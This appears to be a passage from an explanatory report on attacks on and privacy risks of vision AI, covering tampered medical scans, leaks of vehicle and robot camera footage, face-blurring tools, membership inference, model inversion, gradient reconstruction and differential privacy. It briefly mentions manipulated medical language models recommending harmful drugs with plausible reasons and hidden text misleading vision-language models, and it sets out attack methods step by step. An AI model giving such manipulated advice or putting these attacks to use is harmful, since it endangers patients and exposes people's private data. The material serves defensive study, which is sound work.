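Tampering can also affect models that give advice in text. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that manipulated models recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease. Such models can write plausible reasons for a wrong answer, which makes the error harder for non-specialists to notice.

### Documented cases

A brief search of news reports in December 2026 found no documented case of anyone maliciously altering a hospital scan. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci et al., 2026) also found a lack of evidence that medical deepfakes have harmed patients. Doctors could mistake a successful attack for an ordinary misdiagnosis, so some cases may have gone unnoticed.

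The known cases of health fraud using AI involve fakes that are simpler than an attack on a diagnostic model, and fraudsters who can get paid with such fakes have little reason to attack one. *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) describes charges that US prosecutors announced in June 2025 against two marketing executives, who allegedly used AI to fake recordings of patients agreeing to receive medical products, in support of about $703 million in fraudulent claims.

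### Whether an attacker with file access needs adversarial examples

One objection to research on adversarial scans is that anyone who can edit a scan has easier options, such as replacing the whole scan, drawing in a tumour or rewriting the report.

| Change to the file | Misleads software? | Misleads a doctor who reads the scan? | Does the anatomy still match the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another patient's scan | Yes | Yes | No |
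| Added or removed tumour | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Faint adversarial change | Often | No | Yes |
| Hidden text | Often, if a vision-language model reads it | No | Yes |

Finlayson and colleagues reply that X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Software can therefore detect a substituted scan by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones, but it would miss a faint change that leaves the anatomy intact. This only partly answers the objection, because the comparison would also miss a tumour drawn into the patient's own scan.

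Faint changes to a scan are most useful to an attacker where software makes the decisions and people review only a sample. They achieve little if a doctor reads every scan independently, and if nobody looks, a crude forgery works just as well. Suppose an insurer's staff check a random 2% of images, and a clinic submits 50 crude forgeries. The staff have a 64% chance of checking at least one. If the clinic makes faint changes instead, a reviewer sees a real scan with a wrong answer, which looks like a software error. In borderline cases, where specialists disagree about the diagnosis, the reviewer may not notice an error at all.

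Some clinics may also prefer small changes for legal or moral reasons. Finlayson suggests that people who would not submit a forged image might still rotate a real one, or pick the most favourable of several. The objection holds for most attacks on hospitals today, but it weakens as software replaces doctors in reading images. In 2018, US regulators approved the first vision system that could diagnose without a doctor's input.

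### What the safeguards cost a clinic

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed images | Changes made after the scan | Tampering inside the scanner; a favourable choice among real scans | New or updated equipment |
| Access logs | Unusual edits and downloads | Edits made with a stolen password | Staff time to review them |
| Checks at intake | Wrong patients, missing signatures, visible text | Careful changes to unsigned files | Delay for each outside scan |
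| Second reader | Faint changes and hidden text | Convincing false tumours | Doctors' time |
| Monitoring after release | Unusual patterns across many scans | An attack on one patient | An analyst and good records |

A scanner can sign each image with its own key, so that the archive, the model and the doctor's viewer can reject altered files. RSNA recommends signatures that also identify the technologist. Old scanners may not support signing, and legitimate steps such as compression or removing a patient's name invalidate the signature, so the hospital must keep the original or sign each new version. The hospital should also encrypt its internal traffic and inspect it to confirm that the encryption works. Mirsky and colleagues found that many hospitals leave this traffic unencrypted, partly because older equipment cannot handle encryption.

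Access logs are useful only if each person has a separate login. Even then, an intruder using one of the passwords that Mirsky and colleagues captured would have appeared in the log as a member of staff. A second login step, such as a code or a card, makes stolen passwords less useful but slows staff down in an emergency.

Intake checks matter most for scans from other clinics, which may arrive on a disc without a signature. If staff spend three minutes on each of 40 outside scans a day, the checks take two hours. Software can search for embedded text, but a hospital cannot erase all of it, because doctors need the left and right markers and the measurements. Comparing a scan with the patient's earlier ones does not work for new patients, and surgery can make a real scan look wrong.

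A second reader should record a finding before seeing the software's answer. Reading 50,000 X-rays a year at two minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a full-time radiologist's working year. Asking that radiologist to spot fakes as well would be inefficient. At the rates Wang and colleagues measured, the radiologist would wrongly flag about 3,800 real X-rays a year and catch only three or four of every ten fakes made from real X-rays. When a result does not fit the patient's symptoms, a repeat scan or another kind of test is a better check, but it costs more and may expose the patient to more radiation.

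After a hospital or insurer starts using the software, it can monitor the results for patterns. Suppose the software normally finds a disease in 5% of scans, and a clinic submits 200 scans a month. About ten positive results would be normal, while 20 or more would occur by chance in only 0.27% of months. If an insurer monitored 100 such clinics and treated 20 positives as an alarm, its staff would still have to investigate about three false alarms a year. A clinic that altered only two scans a month would probably escape notice.

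## Personal data in the recordings of vehicles, robots and cameras

A camera can harm people even when nobody tampers with it, because its recordings show where they were, who was with them and what they did. Most data-protection laws treat any information about an identifiable person as personal data, which covers faces, number plates and records of a car's movements. The risk depends on who appears in a recording, how much of it leaves the device, who sees it and how long it is kept.

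| | Car or robotaxi | Home robot | Fixed camera network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears | Drivers, passengers and passers-by | Residents and guests | Everyone who passes |
| Who agreed | The owner or passenger, by accepting terms | The buyer, but often not guests or children | Usually nobody, though signs may warn people |
| What it reveals most | Journeys and behaviour in the cabin | Private rooms and daily habits | Where a person or car has been over weeks |
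| Most useful safeguard | Blurring before anyone sees the images | Processing inside the robot | Short storage and limits on searches |

Passengers may not realise how much a car records. Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have up to 29 cameras, as well as microphones. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University, who has used the service, says that the car feels private because it has no driver.

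### What leaves the device and who sees it

A car records far more than it can cheaply upload. If each of eight cameras produces 5 megabits a second after compression, the car generates 18 gigabytes an hour. Developers therefore tend to collect short clips, which software selects after events such as hard braking or a detection error. People then label pedestrians, signs and other objects in many of these clips. According to FI Showroom's summary of a Reuters investigation, Tesla has employed hundreds of people for this work since 2016, first in Africa and later in the United States.

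Nine former Tesla employees told Reuters in 2023 that some staff had privately shared sensitive customer recordings between 2019 and 2022, including views into garages and a video of a naked man approaching a car (Fortune, 2023). Tesla stated in its privacy notice that recordings were anonymous and not linked to a customer or vehicle, but several former employees said that a company program could show where a recording was made (IAPP, *Former Tesla employees allegedly circulated videos of customers captured by their vehicle*, 2023).

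Reuters did not obtain any of the recordings, and some former employees said they had seen sharing only for work purposes, so it is unclear how common the misuse was. *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy violations* (Mollman, 2023) describes a proposed class action that followed within days.

Images from home robots have leaked in a similar way. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported on 15 screenshots from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on a toilet. iRobot had sent the images to the labelling company Scale AI, and workers in Venezuela had posted them in private online groups. iRobot said the robots were modified test units whose users had agreed to send it video.

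Blurring images before publication doesn't protect the people in them from those who label the images. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) describes a collection of Indian traffic-camera images. The labellers worked on the original frames so that they could identify small objects and exact vehicle types, and the team blurred faces and number plates after the labelling was complete.

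### Leaks of stored location data

Leaked location data can expose a company's customers even if no images leak. In November 2024, the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, told Volkswagen's software subsidiary Cariad that data from about 800,000 electric cars was accessible online. Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks* attributes the leak to incorrect settings in two applications. The data included locations accurate to 10 centimetres for 460,000 of the cars, and Der Spiegel was able to track more than 30 Hamburg police cars.

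Złotowski (2025) writes in *Data leak affecting owners of Volkswagen Group electric vehicles*, a question to the European Commission, that the data also recorded when drivers switched their cars on and off, and that outsiders could match it to owners' personal details. Heise reports in *Terabytes of movement data from VW electric cars found* that criminals or intelligence services could have accessed the data without much difficulty. The hackers' discovery does not show that anyone with bad intentions did so.

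### Police access to robotaxi video

Police have asked for robotaxi footage since at least 2023, when forces in San Francisco and Maricopa County, Arizona, obtained search warrants for Waymo video. 404 Media reports that Los Angeles police later published a Waymo clip to find the driver in a hit-and-run. Waymo says it will challenge, limit or reject requests that lack a valid legal basis, such as a warrant or court order, according to Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops*.

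This policy has a downside for crime victims. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) found that most hit-and-runs involving Waymo cars in the Phoenix area go unsolved, and that officers repeatedly requested video they never received. The article does not establish how many of these cases the video would have solved.

A warrant requirement does not limit what a company chooses to report to the police. In July 2026, Waymo disabled a car in San Mateo, California, and called the police about two 15-year-old passengers who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. Police released them to their parents but said that charges could depend on the cabin video. Security expert Bruce Schneier, speaking to NPR, compared such monitoring to a taxi driver's glance in the mirror, but the cabin camera also makes a recording.

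No published figure shows how often Waymo hands over video. Google, which has the same parent company, received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some data in more than 80% of cases, but those figures cover all its platforms.

### Collecting less and processing on the device

Recording less leaves less personal data for anyone to leak or demand. A developer who needs examples of roadworks can collect clips only near roadworks and leave the microphone and cabin camera off. Tesla reduced recording in Sentry Mode, which films the surroundings of a parked car, during an investigation by the Dutch data-protection authority that ended in 2023. It changed the default so that the cameras start recording when someone touches the car, rather than whenever someone passes.

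If a device has to detect people but not identify them, it can process the images itself and then discard them. A drowsiness monitor can measure how long the driver's eyes stay closed, issue a warning and store nothing. A robot vacuum cleaner can turn its camera images into a floor plan and keep only the plan, although that still reveals something about the home. Buyers also have to trust the manufacturer, because a software update could make the device start uploading images. Independent testers can check what the device sends over the network after each update.

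### How many faces blurring misses

Software can blur only the faces and license plates it detects. If a tool blurs 99% of the faces in a collection of a million, 10,000 remain visible. The best tools have not reached 99% in recent tests on driving images.

In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) compared their tool, FM-Anonymize, with four others. They counted a face or license plate as protected if the blur covered at least 80% of the box around it. The table shows the results at default settings on 349 faces and 610 plates from their own street recordings, and how many faces or plates per million would remain unprotected at those rates.

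| Tool | Faces protected | Left per million | Plates protected | Left per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM-Anonymize | 97.1% | 29,000 | 93.4% | 66,000 |
| deface | 96.6% | 34,000 | Faces only | – |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7% | 63,000 | 73.0% | 270,000 |
| EgoBlur | 42.7% | 573,000 | 40.7% | 593,000 |
| Autoware anonymizer | 10.6% | 894,000 | 34.9% | 651,000 |

FM-Anonymize had an advantage on these recordings because the team had tuned it on them, but it did about as well on a separate public dataset, where it protected 97.8% of faces and 95.5% of plates. Results also depend on a tool's settings. When the researchers lowered EgoBlur's detection threshold from 0.9 to 0.5, it protected 59.9% of faces but made many more false detections. A company should therefore test a tool on its own footage before relying on it.

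Video makes the problem worse because each person appears in many frames. If a tool misses a face in 1% of frames, independently, the chance that it misses the face at least once in 30 frames is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

Misses in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the real figure is probably lower. Tracking helps because software that finds a face in frames 10 and 12 can also blur the same place in frame 11.

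Thorough blurring is also slow. FM-Anonymize takes about three seconds per frame on a powerful graphics card, so an hour of video from one camera at 30 frames a second would take 90 hours. This speed is practical for selected clips but not for everything a fleet records. By default, the tool also skips faces smaller than 8 × 8 pixels. Strangers cannot recognise a face that small, but Buettner and colleagues do not rule out that an acquaintance or a machine could.

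Blurring must be strong enough to prevent face recognition. In a test where the attacker had the original images, face-recognition software matched about half of the lightly blurred faces to their originals, but only 3–4% of those given the tool's normal blur. The test did not include software trained to reverse blurring.

### Replacing faces with synthetic ones

Blurring a pedestrian's face makes it harder to tell which way the pedestrian is looking, and developers may need this information to predict whether the person will step into the road. An image generator can instead replace the face with an invented one in the same head position. On Buettner and colleagues' recordings, a score for locating body joints was 79.6 with invented faces and 54.1 with blurring, where 100 means full agreement with the results on the original images. Face recognition software matched 6.2% of the invented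 faces to their originals, compared with 4.0% of the blurred faces.

Replacement faces can look natural without protecting privacy. The team also rebuilt an earlier replacement method, LDFA, whose faces looked more realistic. The software still matched 64.9% of them, partly because LDFA's detector had left some faces unchanged, but the software also matched most of the faces LDFA did alter.

### Identification without a face

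Hiding a person's face removes only one way to identify them. In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of recognition software to match people from 50 original clips to anonymised versions of those clips. They compared different moments of each clip so that the software could not simply match identical poses. Guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

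| Change to the video | Matched by body and clothing | Matched by face | Matched by gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 98.4% | 83.0% |
| Face replaced | 97.5% | 22.4% | 76.6% |
| Whole person blurred | 78.7% | 68.2% | 61.7% |
| Whole person replaced | 24.5% | 4.9% | 42.6% |
| Whole person covered in grey | 6.1% | 4.1% | 21.3% |

Replacing the face did nothing to prevent a match by body and clothing. Gait, the way a person walks, was still recognisable fairly often when the whole body was replaced, because the new figure has to move like the old one for the video to remain useful. Some of the gait was recognisable even when a grey silhouette replaced the person.

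These rates would be lower in a search of a whole city, among far more than 50 people. Each person also wore the same clothes throughout a clip. In harder footage from a museum, the software matched only 29.4% of people by body and clothing, even without anonymisation. But changing clothes does not guarantee protection. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (2026) describes a system that uses a vision-language model to compare people by build, body shape and apparent age when their clothes differ.

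*A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) found that blurring faces only slightly reduced the accuracy of software that matches people between surveillance cameras. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that replacing people in street images cut such matches by 73%, but that acquaintances may still recognise someone by pose and build.

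Place and time can identify a person without an image. Suppose a car in a town of 100,000 people spends its nights on a street with 200 residents and its days at a workplace with 500 staff. If home and workplace are unrelated, about one resident of that street would work there (200 × 500 / 100,000 = 1), so removing the owner's name from the record does little to hide their identity. A network of fixed cameras can build the same pattern from separate sightings, so the exact time and location of each clip need as much protection as the faces in it.

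### Whether anonymised images still train good detectors

Developers sometimes resist anonymisation because they expect it to make their models worse. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, tested this by training models on anonymised street images and evaluating them on unaltered ones. The table shows how well the models found and outlined people, on a scale from 0 to 100.

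| Training images | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| Faces blurred | 34.9 | 31.7 |
| Faces replaced | 35.0 | 31.6 |
| Bodies blurred | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Bodies replaced | 20.3 | 12.8 |

Blurring faces had almost no effect on the models' performance, but blurring whole bodies left them nearly unable to find people. Two other driving datasets support the result for faces. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) found no statistically significant loss in performance from blurred or synthetic faces, and *R-LiViT* (2025) found no significant difference for roadside cameras.

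This is partly because street images contain few clear faces. Hukkelås and Lindseth's software found a face for only 25% of the people in Cityscapes and 7% of those in BDD100K. It found faces for 64% of the people in a general photo collection, where blurring the faces cut the score for locating body joints from 65.2 to 53.5. Replacing them with synthetic faces cut it only to 60.6. Cabin cameras film faces at close range, so the effect of anonymizing them is probably closer to that in the photo collection than to that in street images.

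Models still perform worse after training on recordings in which newer generators have replaced people's whole bodies. In *StablePrivacy* (Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues, 2026), training on replaced bodies lowered the score for detecting and tracking people in video from 44.2 to 34.8, although recognition of actions such as golf swings fell only from 81.3% to 77.5%. A developer may therefore have to keep some original recordings and protect them by restricting access.

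### Limiting access and deleting

Labellers rarely need to know whose car made a recording, so the company can remove the vehicle's identity and exact location before labelling. It can also show workers only the clips assigned to them, block downloads and log every viewing. These measures would have made it harder to share recordings in the way former Tesla staff described, though a worker can still photograph a screen.

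Deleting recordings promptly limits the damage when other safeguards fail. A camera network that records 100,000 number plates a day holds 3 million sightings if it keeps them for 30 days, but 300,000 if it keeps them for three. A deletion schedule must also cover backups, labelled copies and files held by contractors. A model trained on the recordings may retain traces of them even after they are deleted.

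### What European, US and Chinese rules require

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to recordings of identifiable people inside and outside a vehicle. The company that makes the recordings needs a legal basis, must inform people, and may keep the recordings only as long as necessary. People can also request a copy of recordings that show them. In 2022, Lower Saxony's data protection authority fined Volkswagen €1.1 million for several failings, including filming traffic from a test car that had no signs to inform other road users.

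Since July 2026, all new cars in the EU must have a system that warns distracted drivers. Technical rules published by the Council of the EU allow the system to use a camera but forbid it to identify the driver. The system may keep only the data it needs to function, must not share that data with third parties, and must delete it immediately after processing. Rhein-Zeitung's *Datenschützer geben Entwarnung bei Kameras im Auto* (2026) reports that German data-protection officials see no general breach of privacy law in the new monitoring. A separate camera that a robotaxi company uses to watch passengers is subject to the GDPR but not to the limits on driver-warning systems.

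Private owners must also follow rules on recording. For dashcams, these rules differ between European countries, with fines of up to €25,000, according to Interia Motoryzacja's *Tysiące kierowców ma to na szybie*. In August 2026, Poland's regulator fined a homeowner more than 26,000 zloty for filming the street and neighbours, the first such penalty in the country, according to Do Rzeczy's *Potężna kara za monitoring przy domu. Pierwsza taka w Polsce* (2026). Auto24's *Массовая слежка за водителями под угрозой* reports that an appeal court in The Hague has also questioned the government's mass storage of licence plate sightings from Dutch road cameras.

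US rules come mainly from individual states and from the Federal Trade Commission's general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. California residents have the right to see and delete personal data that larger companies hold about them, and a 2023 state law restricts how manufacturers use recordings from cameras inside cars. Illinois requires companies to get consent before collecting face geometry. Passers-by have less protection, because US law generally allows filming in public places. A company that breaks its own privacy promises can still face federal action, so the wording of its privacy notice matters more than in Europe.

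China's vehicle data rules, in force since October 2021, encourage manufacturers to process data inside the car and to leave collection off by default at the start of each drive. If a car has to film people outside it for safety and the company cannot get their consent, the company must anonymise the images before they leave the vehicle, for instance by deleting identifiable people or blurring their faces. Video of the car's surroundings that shows faces or licence plates counts as "important data", which companies must store in China and may send abroad only after a security assessment. A manufacturer that sells the same car in all three markets therefore cannot rely on one central archive of raw video, and in China it may have to blur footage before upload, even if other markets accept blurring afterwards.

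## What trained models and shared updates reveal about people

A model keeps what it learned from its training recordings even after the recordings were deleted. It usually fits its training images slightly better than other images of the same kind, and sometimes it stores details of a particular image. An outsider may be able to recover some of this information even if nobody published the images.

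| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The record in question and the model's confidence scores | Whether the record was in the training data |
| Model inversion | A classifier's scores or weights, and a generator trained on public photographs | A likeness of a person in the training data |
| Extraction of memorised images | Many outputs from an image generator | Near copies of training images |
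| Gradient reconstruction | The model and one participant's training update | The images behind that update |

### Membership inference

The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On an equal mix of training images and others, the guess was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident, only 48% were training images, so it could not reliably identify any training images.

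Average accuracy doesn't show whether an attack exposes a few people with certainty. Suppose attack A always gives the right answer for 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both average 50.05% accuracy. In a database of a million people, A exposes 1,000 with certainty, while B reveals almost nothing about anyone. Researchers therefore report how many members an attack detects when it wrongly flags at most 0.1% of non-members.

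Carlini and colleagues designed a stronger attack, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which tests each record separately:

1. The attacker trains many "shadow models" on similar data, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. The attacker queries each shadow model with the record and converts its confidence *p* in the correct label to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A normal curve fitted to each half shows which values to expect with and without the record.
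3. The attacker queries the real model and calculates how much likelier its answer is under the first curve than under the second. A high ratio indicates a member.

For example, a confidence of 99.9% converts to 6.9. If shadow models trained with the record average 7, those trained without it average 3, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1, then a confidence of 6.9 is about 2,000 times more likely if the record was in the training data.

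In 2021, LiRA detected 8.4% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and 27.6% in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Unusual images were the most exposed. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) notes that LiRA assumes detailed knowledge of how the developer trained the model. The need for this knowledge may be a weak protection, because in one test by Carlini and colleagues a wrong guess about the network's design lowered detection only from 5% to 4%.

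Better training now prevents most of this leakage. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on models trained to avoid fitting the training images much better than new ones (overfitting). They varied the training images more and, in some models, started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the result for the strongest version of LiRA in each case. Random guessing would detect 0.1%.

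| Training data | Training method | Accuracy on new images | Members detected at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Less overfitting | 94.1% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Less overfitting, pretrained | 97.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Less overfitting, pretrained | 83.6% | 2.4% |
| German traffic signs | Standard | 98.7% | 0.3% |
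| German traffic signs | Less overfitting, pretrained | 98.9% | 0.2% |

Pretraining improved both accuracy and privacy here. A developer can easily check for privacy problems by dividing the loss on new images by the loss on training images. The ratio was 71 for the standard CIFAR-10 model and below 2 for the two better models.

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many errors if few candidates are members of the training set. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 people are members, and an attack detects 8.4% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 84 members and 99 other people, so fewer than half of the people flagged are members.

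*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) concludes that these attacks pose a weak threat. None of the 13 attacks reviewed was at once reliable, computationally practical and effective against an accurate model that did not overfit. The review's limit on computation seems too strict for small models, though. Carlini and colleagues needed about six minutes to train a CIFAR-10 model, so training 256 shadow models would take about 26 hours, which is feasible for a determined attacker.

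### Model inversion

Model inversion tries to recreate what a classifier learned about one person. The usual method starts with an image generator *G* trained on public faces, and searches for an input *w* that solves

minimise −log *P*(*y* | *G*(*w*)) + λ · *R*(*w*)

*P* is the probability the classifier gives to the target person *y*, *R* penalises unnatural faces, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. As with evasion, the search is easier for an attacker who has the model's weights.

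Recent papers report success rates above 90% for model inversion attacks, but *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual test exaggerates them. That test counts a face as a success if a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs, assigns it to the right person. Ho and colleagues instead used Gemini 2.0, a vision-language model, to compare each face with four real photographs of the target. One attack's success rate fell from 91.4% to 28.4%, and none of the 27 attack setups reached 80%.

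Many of the false successes were in effect adversarial examples. In one experiment, the second classifier accepted 89% of the faces that did not resemble the target, but only 0.9% of ordinary photographs of other people. The generator's training data also affects an attack's success. One attack succeeded 73.7% of the time when the generator was trained on the same celebrity collection as the classifier, and 48.5% of the time when it was trained on a different collection.

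Those classifiers had one output per person, whereas most deployed face recognisers produce an embedding. *DiffMI* (2025) therefore tests inversion on general recognisers, including FaceNet, ArcFace and two models designed to resist inversion. A company should protect stored embeddings as carefully as the photographs they came from.

### Extraction of memorised images

An image generator can sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes how researchers attacked the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion in 2023 by generating 500 images for each selected prompt. If many of these images are nearly identical even though each started from different random noise, the model has probably memorised a picture.

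The best-known count of recovered training images, also from 2023, comes from models that generate images without prompts. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), researchers trained 16 generators on random halves of CIFAR-10, produced about 1.05 million images and recovered 1,280 different training images, or 2.6% of the collection. They needed the training set to recognise the copies, so an outsider without it would need another way to tell copies from invented images.

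*Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a generated image counts as a copy only if it is much closer to one training picture than to the next closest ones. Mostly the same pictures leaked from every model, so changing the network is unlikely to prevent leaks. Removing duplicates from the training set does help, because pictures that appear many times are the most likely to leak. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) adds that the technique that makes an image follow its prompt more closely also amplifies memorised content.

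These results matter to a hospital that wants to share synthetic scans in place of real ones. Unlike an attacker, the hospital has the training set, so it can compare every synthetic scan with the real ones and withhold any that are too similar. It can't use the rate for CIFAR-10 to predict how many it would find.

### Reconstruction from shared gradients

In federated learning, a server sends a model to several participants, such as hospitals or cars. Each participant trains the model on its own images and returns only a gradient or the changed weights, which the server combines. The images stay with the participants, but the updates depend on them.

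An update to a single layer can reveal an image. Suppose the layer computes *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*, where each *x* is a pixel. The gradient for weight *wᵢ* is then *e* · *xᵢ*, and the gradient for *b* is *e*, where *e* is how fast the loss changes with *s*. Dividing the first by the second gives the exact pixel value. Larger batches make reconstruction harder because the update combines the gradients from all the images. If a pixel is 0.8 in one image and 0.3 in another, and their *e* values are 0.5 and −0.2, the same division gives 0.34 / 0.3 ≈ 1.13, which matches neither pixel value.

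Deep networks rarely allow such a simple calculation, so the attacker searches. Starting from random noise, the attacker computes the gradient *g*(*x*) that a guessed image *x* would produce, and adjusts the image to match the observed gradient *g**:

minimise 1 − cos(*g*(*x*), *g**) + λ · *R*(*x*)

The first term compares the directions of the two gradients, and *R* now penalises grainy pictures. The attack first worked in 2019 on a small network, and researchers later extended it to larger images.

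Current vision models resist the basic attack much better. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker the correct labels and updates from single images, but still recovered nothing recognisable from three object detectors in normal training. One of these, YOLOv8-nano, revealed faint structure when the participant trained it in an unusual mode that keeps some internal statistics fixed. Of five modern ImageNet classifiers, only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable picture. However, the attack accurately reconstructed images from versions of Swin-T and its successor that were adapted to tiny images.

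Most of the team works for Scaleout Systems, which has an interest in the result because it makes federated-learning software. The result is still fairly convincing because the test conditions were generous, but only for a server that follows the rules and has no generator trained on similar images. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) also considers malicious servers, which alter the model to increase leakage. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) studies attacks on vision transformers that participants fine-tune together, and explains how a generator narrows the search to realistic images. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks on large batches and on updates collected over several rounds.

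A sharp reconstruction can be misleading because a generator may invent details that the gradient does not contain. *GUIDE* (2025) criticises an earlier attack's use of only single-image updates as unrealistic.

### A face recogniser, a hospital and a driving fleet

| | Face recogniser | Hospital model | Driving fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main attack | Model inversion | Membership inference | Gradient reconstruction |
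| Likely attacker | Someone with a copy of the model or its scores | Someone who already has the patient's scan | The server's operator, or an intruder |
| What success reveals | A face | A diagnosis | What a particular car recorded |
| First safeguard | Hide scores and protect embeddings | Avoid overfitting | Secure aggregation |

Membership in a training set is most sensitive when everyone in the set has the same condition. If a hospital trains a model only on scans of cancer patients, for instance to grade tumours, confirming that a scan was in the training set reveals that the patient was diagnosed with cancer. The attacker must already have the scan, so the realistic threat is someone who received it without the diagnosis, such as an insurer. If the training set also includes many healthy patients, membership alone reveals much less.

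Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer argue that an attack on an incomplete sample of a population cannot prove a private attribute, because other people may share the details the attacker knows. This objection is weaker for the cancer model, where membership in the training data is itself private. A false claim of membership can also harm a patient.

Privacy concerns can stop a federated project before any attack occurs. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the shared weights might expose patient data, and the providers did not extend the project. The model was trained on tables of patient data, so the results for images may not apply to it.

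Federated learning protects a driving fleet's customers only if the manufacturer does not also collect their raw recordings. The server may know which car sent each update, so reconstructing even part of a recording from an update could show where that car's owner had been. An outsider who queries the finished model is a smaller concern if the model resembles the traffic-sign classifiers above.

### Secure aggregation and limited outputs

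Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of all updates but no single one. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three cars have updates of 3, 5 and 4. The first and second cars share the secret number 10, the first and third share 20, and the second and third share 30. The cars send 3 + 10 + 20 = 33, 5 − 10 + 30 = 25 and 4 − 20 − 30 = −46. The server adds these and gets 12, the correct total. Real systems use much larger random numbers and can still compute the total when some cars drop out.

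The total can still leak information, especially if few cars take part. A server that controls all but one of the participants can subtract their updates from the total and recover the remaining car's update. The cars therefore need proof that enough genuine participants have joined.

A service can make membership inference and inversion harder by returning only a label or rounding its scores. These limits do not protect a model that runs on a phone or in a car, where an attacker may be able to copy the weights. Some attacks need only labels, although Carlini and colleagues left open how well they work at low false-alarm rates.

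### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result, whichever attack comes later. Let *M* be the training procedure, and let *X* and *X′* be two datasets that differ in one record. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

*P*(*M*(*X*) in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε · *P*(*M*(*X′*) in *S*) + δ

With δ = 0, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, which is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and 2,981 for ε = 8. The term δ allows for rare results that break this limit, and it has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. With δ = 0.001, a program that published each of a million records with a probability of 0.001 would satisfy the definition while revealing about 1,000 of them.

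The usual training method computes a separate gradient for each example and clips it, which means scaling any gradient longer than a limit *C* down to length *C*. The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and updates the weights. Clipping limits each example's influence, and the noise hides what remains. Each step uses some of the privacy budget, so the program has to calculate the total ε over all of training.

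In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) measured how much differential privacy reduces classification performance on chest X-rays and on retinal images of diabetic eye disease. The table shows results for one network pretrained on ImageNet. The AUC score is 100 for perfect ranking of images by disease and 50 for guessing. The third column gives the highest detection rate that any membership attack could reach at 0.1% false alarms, calculated from the definition of differential privacy with δ ignored.

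| ε | Factor *e*^ε | Most members an attack could detect | Chest X-ray AUC | Retinal AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 78.5 | 69.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| 5 | 148 | 14.8% | 81.0 | 79.8 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 82.6 | 80.8 |
| No privacy | No limit | 100% | 87.6 | 83.6 |

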